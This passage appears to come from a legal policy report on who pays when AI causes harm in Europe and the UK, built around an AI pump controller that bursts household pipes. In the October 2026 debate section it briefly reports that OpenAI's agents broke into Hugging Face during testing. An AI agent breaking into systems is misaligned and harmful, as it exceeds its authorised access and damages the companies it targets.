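A careful company could have got all four right without predicting what the controller would do on any given night, so unforeseeability fails as a general defence.

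The defence that a harm was unforeseeable still works in some cases. Anyone can foresee that an AI system might go wrong, and if that were enough to establish fault, fault liability would in effect become strict liability. English law also lets people disregard some small risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, and the House of Lords rejected her claim because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. The blackout on the regional grid is harder to judge. The company had chosen, limited and monitored its controller, but only one substation at a time. Whether that was careless depends on whether competent grid engineers were already testing such settings across the whole network. Once one such blackout became widely known, the next company would have a much weaker defence.

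If the water company had taken proper care over all four decisions and the pipes had still burst, the negligence claim would fail, and the householders would bear the loss unless strict liability applied.

### Proving that carelessness caused the damage

The householders must also show that the pipes would probably have survived if the company had been careful. English lawyers call this the "but for" test. An opaque controller makes the test harder to apply, but the householders may not need to know why the controller set that pressure. An expert could replay that night in a simulator with a pressure cap and see whether the pipes would have held. The Taskforce expects such experiments, including comparisons of different safeguards, to fill some of the gaps.

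A company's lack of records to replay may count against it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had never measured the noise on its ships, so a seaman's family could not prove how loud the ships had been. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. Lawyers already advise clients with this kind of risk in mind. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians record why they used an AI tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer.

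Two exceptions to the "but for" test could matter. In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not establish whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that each employer had materially increased the risk. Some lawyers would extend this exception to opaque AI, but the courts have so far confined it to personal injury, so it would not cover burst pipes. The second exception applies when several careless parties contribute to a single harm and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The supplier's poor training data and the company's loose limits might combine in this way, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the exception should not apply to AI.

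A defendant could also argue that the machine's decision broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the damage. The Taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain even when the child acts deliberately. The comparison works at least as well for a controller, because the supplier and the company chose its goals, while parents can hardly choose a child's goals.

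### Handing the task to a machine

A company that hands a task to someone else does not always hand over the liability, and the rules depend on who that is.

| Who set the pressure | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee, carelessly | Company liable for her fault | Company liable unless it chose and supervised her carefully | Company liable for her fault |
| An independent contractor, carelessly | Usually only for the company's own fault | Usually only for the company's own fault | Usually only for the company's own fault |
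| An AI system | For the company's own fault, or under a non-delegable duty | For the company's own fault | For its own fault, or possibly as keeper of the thing that did the damage |

The English employer's liability is vicarious, meaning that it pays for a wrong that another person committed. The Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person and commits no wrong. A company could therefore reduce its liability by automating a job, without making anyone safer. If a tired engineer carelessly sets the pressure too high, the company must pay even if it hired and trained her well. If it replaces her with a controller that makes the same mistake, the householders must show that the company itself was at fault.

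German law has less of this problem because employers there are liable for their own presumed fault in choosing or supervising staff. Mayrhofer argues that the underlying duties to select, instruct and supervise apply in principle to technical devices as well. A company that combines people and AI must also coordinate the two. Whether the presumption of fault extends to AI systems is disputed, and if it does not, the claimant has more to prove.

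Some duties in English law are non-delegable, which means that the person or organisation that owes them remains liable even when someone else does the work. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a company. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust may be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and it cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. It can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards, as Mills & Reeve point out, but it is entitled to one only if the developer is also liable for the damage.

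The example may not work when nobody was careless. In *Woodland* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson, the UK Supreme Court said the non-delegable duty applies where the contractor was negligent in the task. An AI tool cannot be negligent, so if its developer was careful too, a court would have to decide whether the tool's error alone can amount to a failure of care. The Taskforce evidently thinks it can. If the courts agree, patients will be better protected than the water company's customers, unless judges recognise a similar duty for utilities.

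A company can delegate work to a machine, but it always keeps the duty to choose, limit and supervise that machine with care. In England and Germany, it may escape liability if the machine makes a mistake that would have counted as carelessness in an employee.

### What NIS2 requires of operators and their boards

The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity imposes duties before any damage occurs, whereas private claims are uncertain and come afterwards. Article 21 requires operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage the risks to their network and information systems, and to limit the effect of incidents on the people they serve. Authorities judge proportionality by the operator's size and exposure to risk, the likelihood and severity of incidents, the state of the art and the cost of the measures. A court would weigh largely the same factors in a negligence claim.

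The Article then lists ten minimum measures, including risk analysis, backups and crisis management, staff training and access control. Two of them are especially important for a controller bought from a supplier. The company must manage supply-chain security, taking account of each direct supplier's weaknesses, and have procedures to assess whether its own measures work.

It is less clear whether NIS2 covers a bad decision by an uncompromised controller. An attacker who fed it false pressure readings would clearly cause an incident, but on the night of the flood nobody attacked anything and all the data stayed intact. Still, the directive defines an incident to include events that compromise the availability of services offered through network and information systems, and its recitals mention system failures and human error as well as malicious acts. An operator would therefore be unwise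 to assume that its AI is outside the law because no attacker was involved.

Article 20 requires board members to approve the measures, oversee how the company carries them out and take training. Each government must ensure that board members can be held liable for the company's breaches. If other enforcement fails against an operator in the directive's stricter category, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. In the UK and most of the EU, directors also owe duties of care under company law, but generally to the company and not to its customers, so the householders would usually have to sue the company and leave it to recover the money from its directors.

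The Netherlands implemented NIS2 through the *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (Staatsblad, 2026), an Act of 8 July 2026 that has applied since 15 August. It calls the duty to take security measures a *zorgplicht*, or "duty of care". According to Law & More's *NIS2 and the Dutch Cybersecurity Act*, the government expects the Act to cover about 8,000 organisations, many of which had no cybersecurity obligations before. In a note on the accompanying decree, the government explains that ministers can specify the duty differently for each sector, so a water company and a hospital may face different rules.

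Dutch boards can delegate daily work to a security officer, but they keep final responsibility for managing cyber risk and must themselves know enough to judge the measures, according to Security Management's *Eerste Kamer stemt in met Cyberbeveiligingswet*. Breaches can lead to substantial fines and even personal liability for directors, according to van Druten's *The Dutch Cybersecurity Act will enter into force on 15 August 2026* (2026). A director who approved the pump controller without asking who could switch it off would find it hard to defend that decision.

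The Dutch name, *zorgplicht*, is slightly misleading for flood victims because in a civil case it means a duty towards the person harmed. This duty is a regulatory one that public authorities enforce.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

From December 2027, the water company will also have duties as a deployer under Article 26 of the AI Act. It must arrange human oversight and use the controller according to the supplier's instructions. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The two ageing pressure sensors belong to the company, so it could not easily blame the supplier for their readings.

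The company must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is very short for a civil claim, because householders in England generally have six years to sue for damage to their property, and some will not consult a lawyer until their insurer has refused to pay. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have complied with the AI Act but still struggle to explain to a judge why it no longer had the evidence.

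The company also cannot wait for proof of danger before it suspends the controller. A series of calls about rattling pipes might be reason enough. The pumps must keep running, so the company can suspend the controller safely only if it has a working fallback and has practised using it. Separate rules govern the reporting of serious incidents.

Safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt from Article 27, which requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

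### Breaking the rules and following them

If the company breaches one of these duties, the householders' position depends on where they sue. In France, breaking a statutory rule is itself a civil fault, so they would mainly have to prove damage and causation. German law allows a claim under section 823(2) of the Civil Code if the rule was meant to protect people like the claimant. Under the Dutch Civil Code, the rule must similarly have been meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, and it is debatable whether a cybersecurity law is meant to prevent damage to plumbing. English courts allow a claim for breach of a statute only if Parliament intended one, and otherwise treat the breach as evidence of carelessness. The AI Act is not part of English law, but an English judge could still treat it as a sign of what careful operators do.

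Compliance helps a defendant but is seldom decisive. The Court of Justice's ruling on the cracked Dublin youth centre showed that a presumption of conformity need not settle a private dispute. Mayrhofer's practical explanation is that written standards rarely cover every situation, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. Even where the AI Act applies, a requirement such as effective human oversight leaves much for the courts to interpret.

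An English case about noisy textile factories shows roughly how far complying with a standard protects a company from liability. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a worker had lost some of her hearing at noise levels that an official code of practice then accepted. The Supreme Court decided, by a majority, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until better knowledge of the danger became widespread, but employers that understood the danger earlier had to act sooner. By analogy, a company could rely on an AI standard until its own monitoring data showed that the standard was inadequate. Careful monitoring would then remove this defence, though a company that avoided monitoring for that reason would probably be careless on other grounds.

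Htin describes a Texas statute that protects developers from liability if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as that of the US standards agency NIST. The AI Act gives no such protection against civil claims. Developers of AI agents also had little to comply with in early 2026, when, according to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically about agents.

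### When doing without AI is careless

A company might be careless in refusing to use AI, as well as in using it badly. The Taskforce says that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent member of their profession would have done so. Its examples include a radiologist who does not use a system that could have detected a cancer, and a solicitor who fails to tell a client with a huge volume of documents that AI could help to review them. A&O Shearman note that the suggestion has surprised some people, since professionals normally choose their own tools. They infer from the radiologist example that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome.

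Liability for failing to adopt a useful technology predates AI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. English courts give more weight to what respectable professionals do, so a claimant there would usually not succeed until a good part of the profession had adopted the tool.

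Refusing to use an AI system probably becomes careless when good evidence shows that it is safer in the operator's conditions, the operator can afford to run it properly, and no other precaution works about as well. The first condition is demanding because the evidence has to cover the system together with the people who would supervise it, and experiments show that people often lose part of such a system's benefit. The evidence also has to come from similar conditions, since a controller that performed well in a new town may do badly in one with old pipes.

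Even then, an individual claimant may be unable to prove causation. Suppose the old pumps burst pipes in ten homes a year, and a controller would have spared four. If nobody can tell which four, each householder can show only a 40% chance that the controller would have saved her pipes. English law normally requires more than 50%, so all ten claims would fail, even though the company's refusal had damaged four homes. A regulator with the power to set safety requirements could still order the company to change its pumps, because it would not have to prove which homes would have been spared.

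## Liability without fault: defective products and proposals for reform

A householder who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim against the maker of the pump controller. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by their defective products, however careful they were. But the 1985 rules fit AI badly. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) explain in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that lawyers took "product" to mean tangible goods, and that whether a product was defective depended partly on when it went into circulation. These rules suit physical goods better than software that its maker keeps changing.

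The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules for products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The originally published text used 9 December, which would have left products introduced on that day outside both the old law and the new. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

The water company's present controller is older, so the 1985 rules still govern it, though that may change. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat a substantially modified product as a new one. If the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, the product counts as newly supplied when the change happens. A controller substantially modified by its own learning in 2028 would therefore probably come under the new directive,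 even without a new sale.

### What counts as a product, and who made it

Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or pays for it by subscription. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's system under its own brand, and *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) stresses this point for firms that resell AI agents. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a water company whose data team wrote its controller would be the controller's manufacturer.

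Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a supplier that builds such software into its controller is liable for any defect in it. Information is not a product either, which may complicate claims over systems that only give advice. If an engineer raises the pressure on an AI tool's advice, the tool's supplier could argue that the harm came from information, as with a bad manual. The householder would reply that it came from defective software, which seems the better view, since the software generated the advice.

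### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a supplier sells a new controller to a water company in an EU country in March 2027 and retrains it every month. In May 2029 it raises the pressure one night and bursts the pipes inside four houses. One householder, who also runs a shop, loses €60,000:

| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Floors, walls and furniture | €44,000 | Yes |
| Van used for the family and the shop | €9,000 | Yes, because the use is mixed |
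| Stock kept only for the shop | €5,000 | No |
| Takings lost while the shop had no water | €2,000 | No |

She can therefore claim €53,000. If her insurer has already paid her, it can bring the claim in her place. Governments cannot cap the amount, and the supplier cannot limit it by contract.

A person harmed by a defective product can sue the supplier. If the supplier is outside the EU, the person can also sue the importer or the supplier's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

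She may also have a product claim against the water company, because water, gas and electricity count as products. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local grid operator liable as a manufacturer after a voltage surge damaged a customer's appliances. The court treated the operator as a manufacturer because it had transformed the electricity to a lower voltage. A householder could try the same argument about water at excessive pressure, though courts need not accept the comparison.

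Next she needs evidence. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, such as a plumber's report and her neighbours' accounts of rattling pipes, the court must order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The supplier may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them clearly. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

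This duty binds only the parties to the case. If she sues only the supplier and the water company holds the logs, her access to them depends on national law, which is a good practical reason to sue both.

The householder still has to prove damage, defect and causation, but the court must presume that the controller was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it had to.
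- The controller breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, for instance because it lacks a logging function that the law demands.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

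The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption about safety requirements. A controller sold in March 2027 predates the Act's high-risk duties and may never become subject to them, so the householder would have fewer mandatory requirements to rely on.

The claimant can also rely on one more rule, which the legislators wrote largely with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, even after disclosure, the court must presume what she cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why that makes her case hard to prove.

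This can make a supplier pay for damage it probably did not cause. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the controller was defective and, if it was, 60% likely that the defect burst her pipes. A court that presumed both would order payment even though the probability that a defect burst her pipes is only 36%. But the supplier can rebut either presumption, and it has far better access to the facts than she does.

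### The supplier's defences

| Defence | Would it help here? |
|---|---|
| The company never put the product on the market or into service | No, the supplier sold it |
| The defect probably arose after the sale | Not if it came from software within the supplier's control |
| The defect resulted from complying with the law | Only if a legal rule dictated the dangerous feature |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Only if the most advanced knowledge available would not have revealed it |

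The manufacturer's control matters most for a self-regulating system. A product stays within its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates, machine learning or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that retrains its controller every month therefore cannot avoid liability for such defects by showing that the controller was safe when it left the factory.

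If the water company's own data team retrains the controller without the supplier's consent, and the retraining amounts to a substantial modification, the company becomes liable as a manufacturer unless it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the liability of whoever supplied a defective product, but the householder's carelessness may reduce it.

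The last defence in the table is the strict-liability version of the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It is narrower than the negligence argument because it depends on the best knowledge anyone could have had, not what this supplier knew, and includes knowledge that emerges up to the time the supplier gives up control of the product. If researchers in 2028 publish a way to find the fault, a supplier still sending updates in 2029 can no longer rely on the scientific knowledge available in 2027.

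The householder has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. A separate ten-year limit (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear) runs from when the product went on the market, and only a substantial modification restarts it. Suppose the supplier retrains the controller monthly for a decade, always within the limits it documented. If a version released in April 2037 bursts a pipe in May 2037, the claim has already expired, although the faulty version is a month old. The recitals suggest that a new version is not a separate product, though a claimant might argue that it is.

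### When a system harms someone within its stated error rate

Suppose the supplier stated that the controller would choose a dangerous pressure no more than once in a million decisions, and the controller stayed within that limit. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The supplier would argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, and that a controller that performs as described is working properly.

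Several provisions count against this. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, and a householder has never seen the supplier's figures. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, any failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. Many safety components in infrastructure have that purpose. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

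If every harmful output proved a defect, "defective" would mean no more than "harmful". A bottle with a flaw in its glass differs from the others made in the same factory, whereas every copy of a learned controller may contain the same weakness because the error is part of the design.

English courts have disagreed about similar problems under the 1985 rules. In a 2001 case, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for it. The High Court still held the infected blood defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and had not accepted the risk. In 2016 another High Court judge rejected a claim over an artificial hip whose steel stem had broken. He thought that no such product could be completely safe, and that a court could weigh its benefits and the warnings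 to surgeons.

How a court assesses a defect affects the supplier's incentive to make its product safer. Suppose excessive pressure from the old pumps damaged ten homes a year, and pressure from the new controller damages six, at €15,000 each. If the court considers the overall rate, the supplier can point to the four homes spared and pay nothing, so it has little financial reason to reduce the number from six to five. If the court considers each night separately, the supplier pays €90,000 a year and saves €15,000 for every further home it spares. But it then has to add the €90,000 to its price, while a company that carefully runs its worse old pumps may owe nothing in negligence. Strict liability for the safer technology alone could therefore slow its adoption.

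A stated error rate will probably be relevant evidence but a poor defence by itself. One dangerous setting in a million may be acceptable if it wastes energy, but not if it floods a house when a cheap pressure cap would have prevented the flood. Publishing the rate also makes it harder for the supplier to claim that a defect was undiscoverable. In the blood case, the judge held that a producer cannot use that defence once the risk is known, even if nobody could detect the defect in a particular bag.

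### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. The water company cannot use it to recover the cost of a burst main from its supplier and has to rely on its contract or prove fault. A company that owns a flooded café cannot claim under the directive either. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

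These exclusions matter more as AI agents start to handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. If a defect causes an agent to empty a customer's account, she has suffered no injury or property damage, so the directive does not cover her loss.

Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament based on the 1985 rules. Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a householder in Belfast may soon have a better claim against a software supplier than a householder in Birmingham would.

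### Which countries have adopted it

EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found only three that had finished:

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Complete | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
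| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws implementing the directive in the autumn. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a householder in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law or seek compensation from the state for its delay. Judges must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

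National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding test for "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumptions easier to obtain. The directive generally forbids stricter or laxer national rules, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two countries can use this test.

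### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have applied to people and companies that use AI as well as those that make it. Businesses could have brought claims, and national law would have determined which kinds of loss were covered, so the directive could have helped with some of the claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

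The proposal had two main parts. The first would have let a court order a provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The second would have let the court presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, but only if the claimant showed that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused damage.

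In the pump case, a householder might have shown that the water company ignored its monitoring data. She would not have had to trace how that led the controller to choose a particular pressure. But if the company had been careful, the proposal would not have helped her, because it did not introduce strict liability.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the AI liability directive was needed. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who had heard from many stakeholders that "there is no known case" that existing law would not cover. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the file, replied that one set of rules would be simpler than 27 national ones. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that a parliamentary research study of September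 2024 recommended going further than the Commission, with a wider scope and strict liability.

In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported. That May, Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the proposal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, the committee argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the directive redundant, and that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios for lack of market data. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Two months later, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against challenging it in court.

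### The October 2026 debate

Liability came up again after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and it took up much of Parliament's debate on global AI rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the law's withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, saying nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable.

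Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Her side was not entirely united, as Voss proposed international inspections with liability requirements, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said it had supported the withdrawn directive, but national governments were very reluctant.

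The new Product Liability Directive will make the maker of an AI system liable much as the maker of a charger is, which weakens the charger comparison. The better argument for a new act is that the directive leaves some harms uncovered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company and OpenAI was still testing the agents, so Hugging Face would have had no claim under the directive even if the break-in had happened after December 2026.

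Kokalari's reply doesn't answer this point, since the AI Act provides for fines but not compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the Act, has made the same objection. Kokalari's concern about competitiveness deserves more weight, but a liability act would also bind American and Chinese companies that cause harm in Europe. The main uncertainty is how many victims existing law leaves without compensation. Soares describes the difficulty of proving fault and causation, but names no claimant who lost because the withdrawn directive was not in force.

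*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raises similar concerns and lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the rules on AI. Most of the other nine concern ways to prevent harm, including controls on training and internal use, independent checks of safety claims and a power to stop a system. With these measures in place, nobody would have to wait for a company to decide to act. Liability would supplement them, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it.

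### Four ways to allocate the loss

| Model | Who has most reason to prevent harm | What the victim must prove | How easily insurers could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault with eased proof | Anyone a court might find careless | Damage, and enough to trigger the presumptions | Fairly easily, since it resembles existing cover |
| Strict liability for operators | The operator | That its system caused the damage | More easily with a cap |
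| Strict liability for developers, including during testing | The developer | That its system caused the damage | With difficulty, since one fault may affect every customer |
| Channelling to one party, with compulsory cover | The chosen party | Damage, and that it came from the covered activity | Only with a cap or state support |

Strict liability makes a company pay even for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented, so the company also has a reason to consider whether to run the system at all. Buiten and colleagues report two common justifications for strict liability: the person liable can reduce the risk, or created it and profits from it. They also point out that autonomous systems shift control from users to producers, which may justify giving producers more responsibility.

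The supplier and the water company both keep some control over the pump controller. Suppose it causes an average of €200,000 of damage a year. The supplier could check every setting in a simulator for €30,000, which would prevent €100,000 of the damage. The water company could replace its ageing sensors for €20,000 and prevent another €60,000. If the law makes only the company pay for the damage, the company will replace the sensors, but it will get the simulator check only if it knows enough to ask and can bargain for it. If only the supplier pays, it has to persuade the company to replace the sensors.

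Such bargaining may disadvantage the weaker party. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that large developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often worse placed to prevent harm. This is a serious objection to making only operators liable. But operator liability helps claimants, because a householder can easily identify her water company and may never find out who trained its controller.

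In October 2020, the European Parliament drafted a regime that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for the harm it caused. Operators would have had to carry insurance, and compensation for property damage would have been capped at €1 million per incident, shared among victims in proportion to their losses. If an AI controller had flooded 400 homes and caused €60,000 of damage to each, each household would have received €2,500. Buiten and colleagues note that strict liability usually comes with such limits, so victims who want full compensation also have to bring a fault claim.

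The case for holding developers strictly liable is strongest when they test their systems. A developer that tests an agent's ability to attack computers chooses the task and builds the containment, and outsiders can do little to protect themselves from an experiment they don't know about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, according to Stanciuc. A rule covering every small experiment would be harder to defend, because it could burden university researchers whose systems pose no such danger.

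Channelling goes further by directing every claim to one party. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, victims of an accident claim from the operator of the installation, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The operator is liable without fault and must hold insurance or other financial security. Since 2022, the minimum liability for a major installation has been €700 million. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposes a regime for high-risk AI that also centres on a single responsible operator.

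Making one party liable for all the harm, as nuclear law does, spares victims the work of sorting out who did what, which helps when a model developer, a supplier and a water company all blame each other. But a nuclear plant has one obvious operator and governments license it in advance, while an AI agent may run on one company's model, with another's tools, for a customer in a third country. Protecting everyone else from liability also removes their direct reason to be careful, unless the liable party can recover its money from them. The Product Liability Directive instead makes all liable manufacturers answerable for the whole loss and leaves them to divide it afterwards.

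For most infrastructure, it seems best for the operator to pay the victim first and keep a right, which no contract can remove, to recover the money from the supplier. Victims would then have a single route to payment, but whoever could have prevented the damage would not be excused. Developers would have to be directly liable for harm during their own tests, because there is no separate operator at that stage.

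### Whether insurers will cover AI

Compulsory insurance helps victims only if insurers are willing to sell it, and the signs are mixed. *Unveiling the quasi-regulatory landscape* (2025), by the insurance broker WTW, describes the future of cover for AI risks as unclear. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that the insurer Mosaic has said others see the technology as too much of a "black box".

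Some American insurers have started to exclude AI from their cover. Seampoint's *The AI Liability Squeeze* quotes a W. R. Berkley exclusion for renewals from January 2026 that covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Read literally, the exclusion could leave a company uninsured because its supplier used AI. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, however, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) see a growing American market for policies on AI agents and cybersecurity.

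Opacity is only part of the difficulty, since insurers cover many things they do not understand in detail. They also need losses that are unlikely to happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 water companies each have a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a year. An insurer covering them all expects to pay €10 million. If the losses are independent, €20 million will cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years. But if all 1,000 companies use the same controller, and the 1% is the chance of a bad update that reaches every one of them, the expected annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes €1 billion in a year when that happens.

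Liability law can affect whether an insurance market develops. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies are liable for them, because a company that will never have to pay has little to insure. An adviser to Voss made a more reassuring point in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, citing a Commission figure that 85% of products and services in the EU's internal market already have insurance. However, that figure is weak evidence about insurance for systems that can fail everywhere at once.

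If insurers refused to cover a class of AI, a duty to insure would in effect ban it. This might be sensible for an agent that nobody can contain. But insurers may also refuse because they lack data, and a water company that could not buy cover for a good controller would have to return to its old pumps, even if they burst more pipes.

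## Energy, water and digital networks: who answers for an outage

European law deals less well with harm from a loss of power, water or phone signal than with harm like the water damage caused when the pump controller burst a main. This is true both in deciding which AI systems need strict rules and who has to pay.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

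The Act's recitals distinguish protecting infrastructure from running it. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as those that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". For example, a data centre's fire alarm is a safety component because it protects the centre, which can run without it.

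The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, apply this distinction to particular products. They list six safety functions, ranging from detecting dangerous conditions or worn parts to triggering a safe stop. AI that only informs, organises or optimises does not count as performing a safety function.

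| System | High-risk, according to the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes | It warns of dangerous pressure |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other equipment handles safety |
| Tool that looks for intruders in a grid's computer network | No | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Cameras, radar and drones that guard an electricity site | Yes | They protect the site physically |
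| AI that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | A malfunction could cause accidents |
| Voltage controller | No example given | |

The draft is less consistent than the table suggests. It classifies an AI system that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the system supports decisions about load, stability or shutdowns, but not a system that warns the control room of an impending outage so that an operator can switch loads. The Commission's reason is partly that the warning system only gives the operator more options and does not act by itself. Yet the same draft says that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III. A supplier of grid software could therefore cite the draft to argue either that its system is high-risk or that it is not.

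The voltage controller is a harder case because its job is to run the grid efficiently, while the limiter, the monitor and the simple fallback controller protect it. Based on the recital alone, the supplier has a good argument that the voltage controller is not a safety component.

The July 2026 amendment weakens that argument. Under its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), even a system that only optimises performance counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

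The Commission wrote its examples before this amendment, and the one about AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, now looks doubtful. The draft accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but excludes the system because it has no direct link to the harm. The voltage controller is more like the traffic lights, since its set-points take effect without a human decision.

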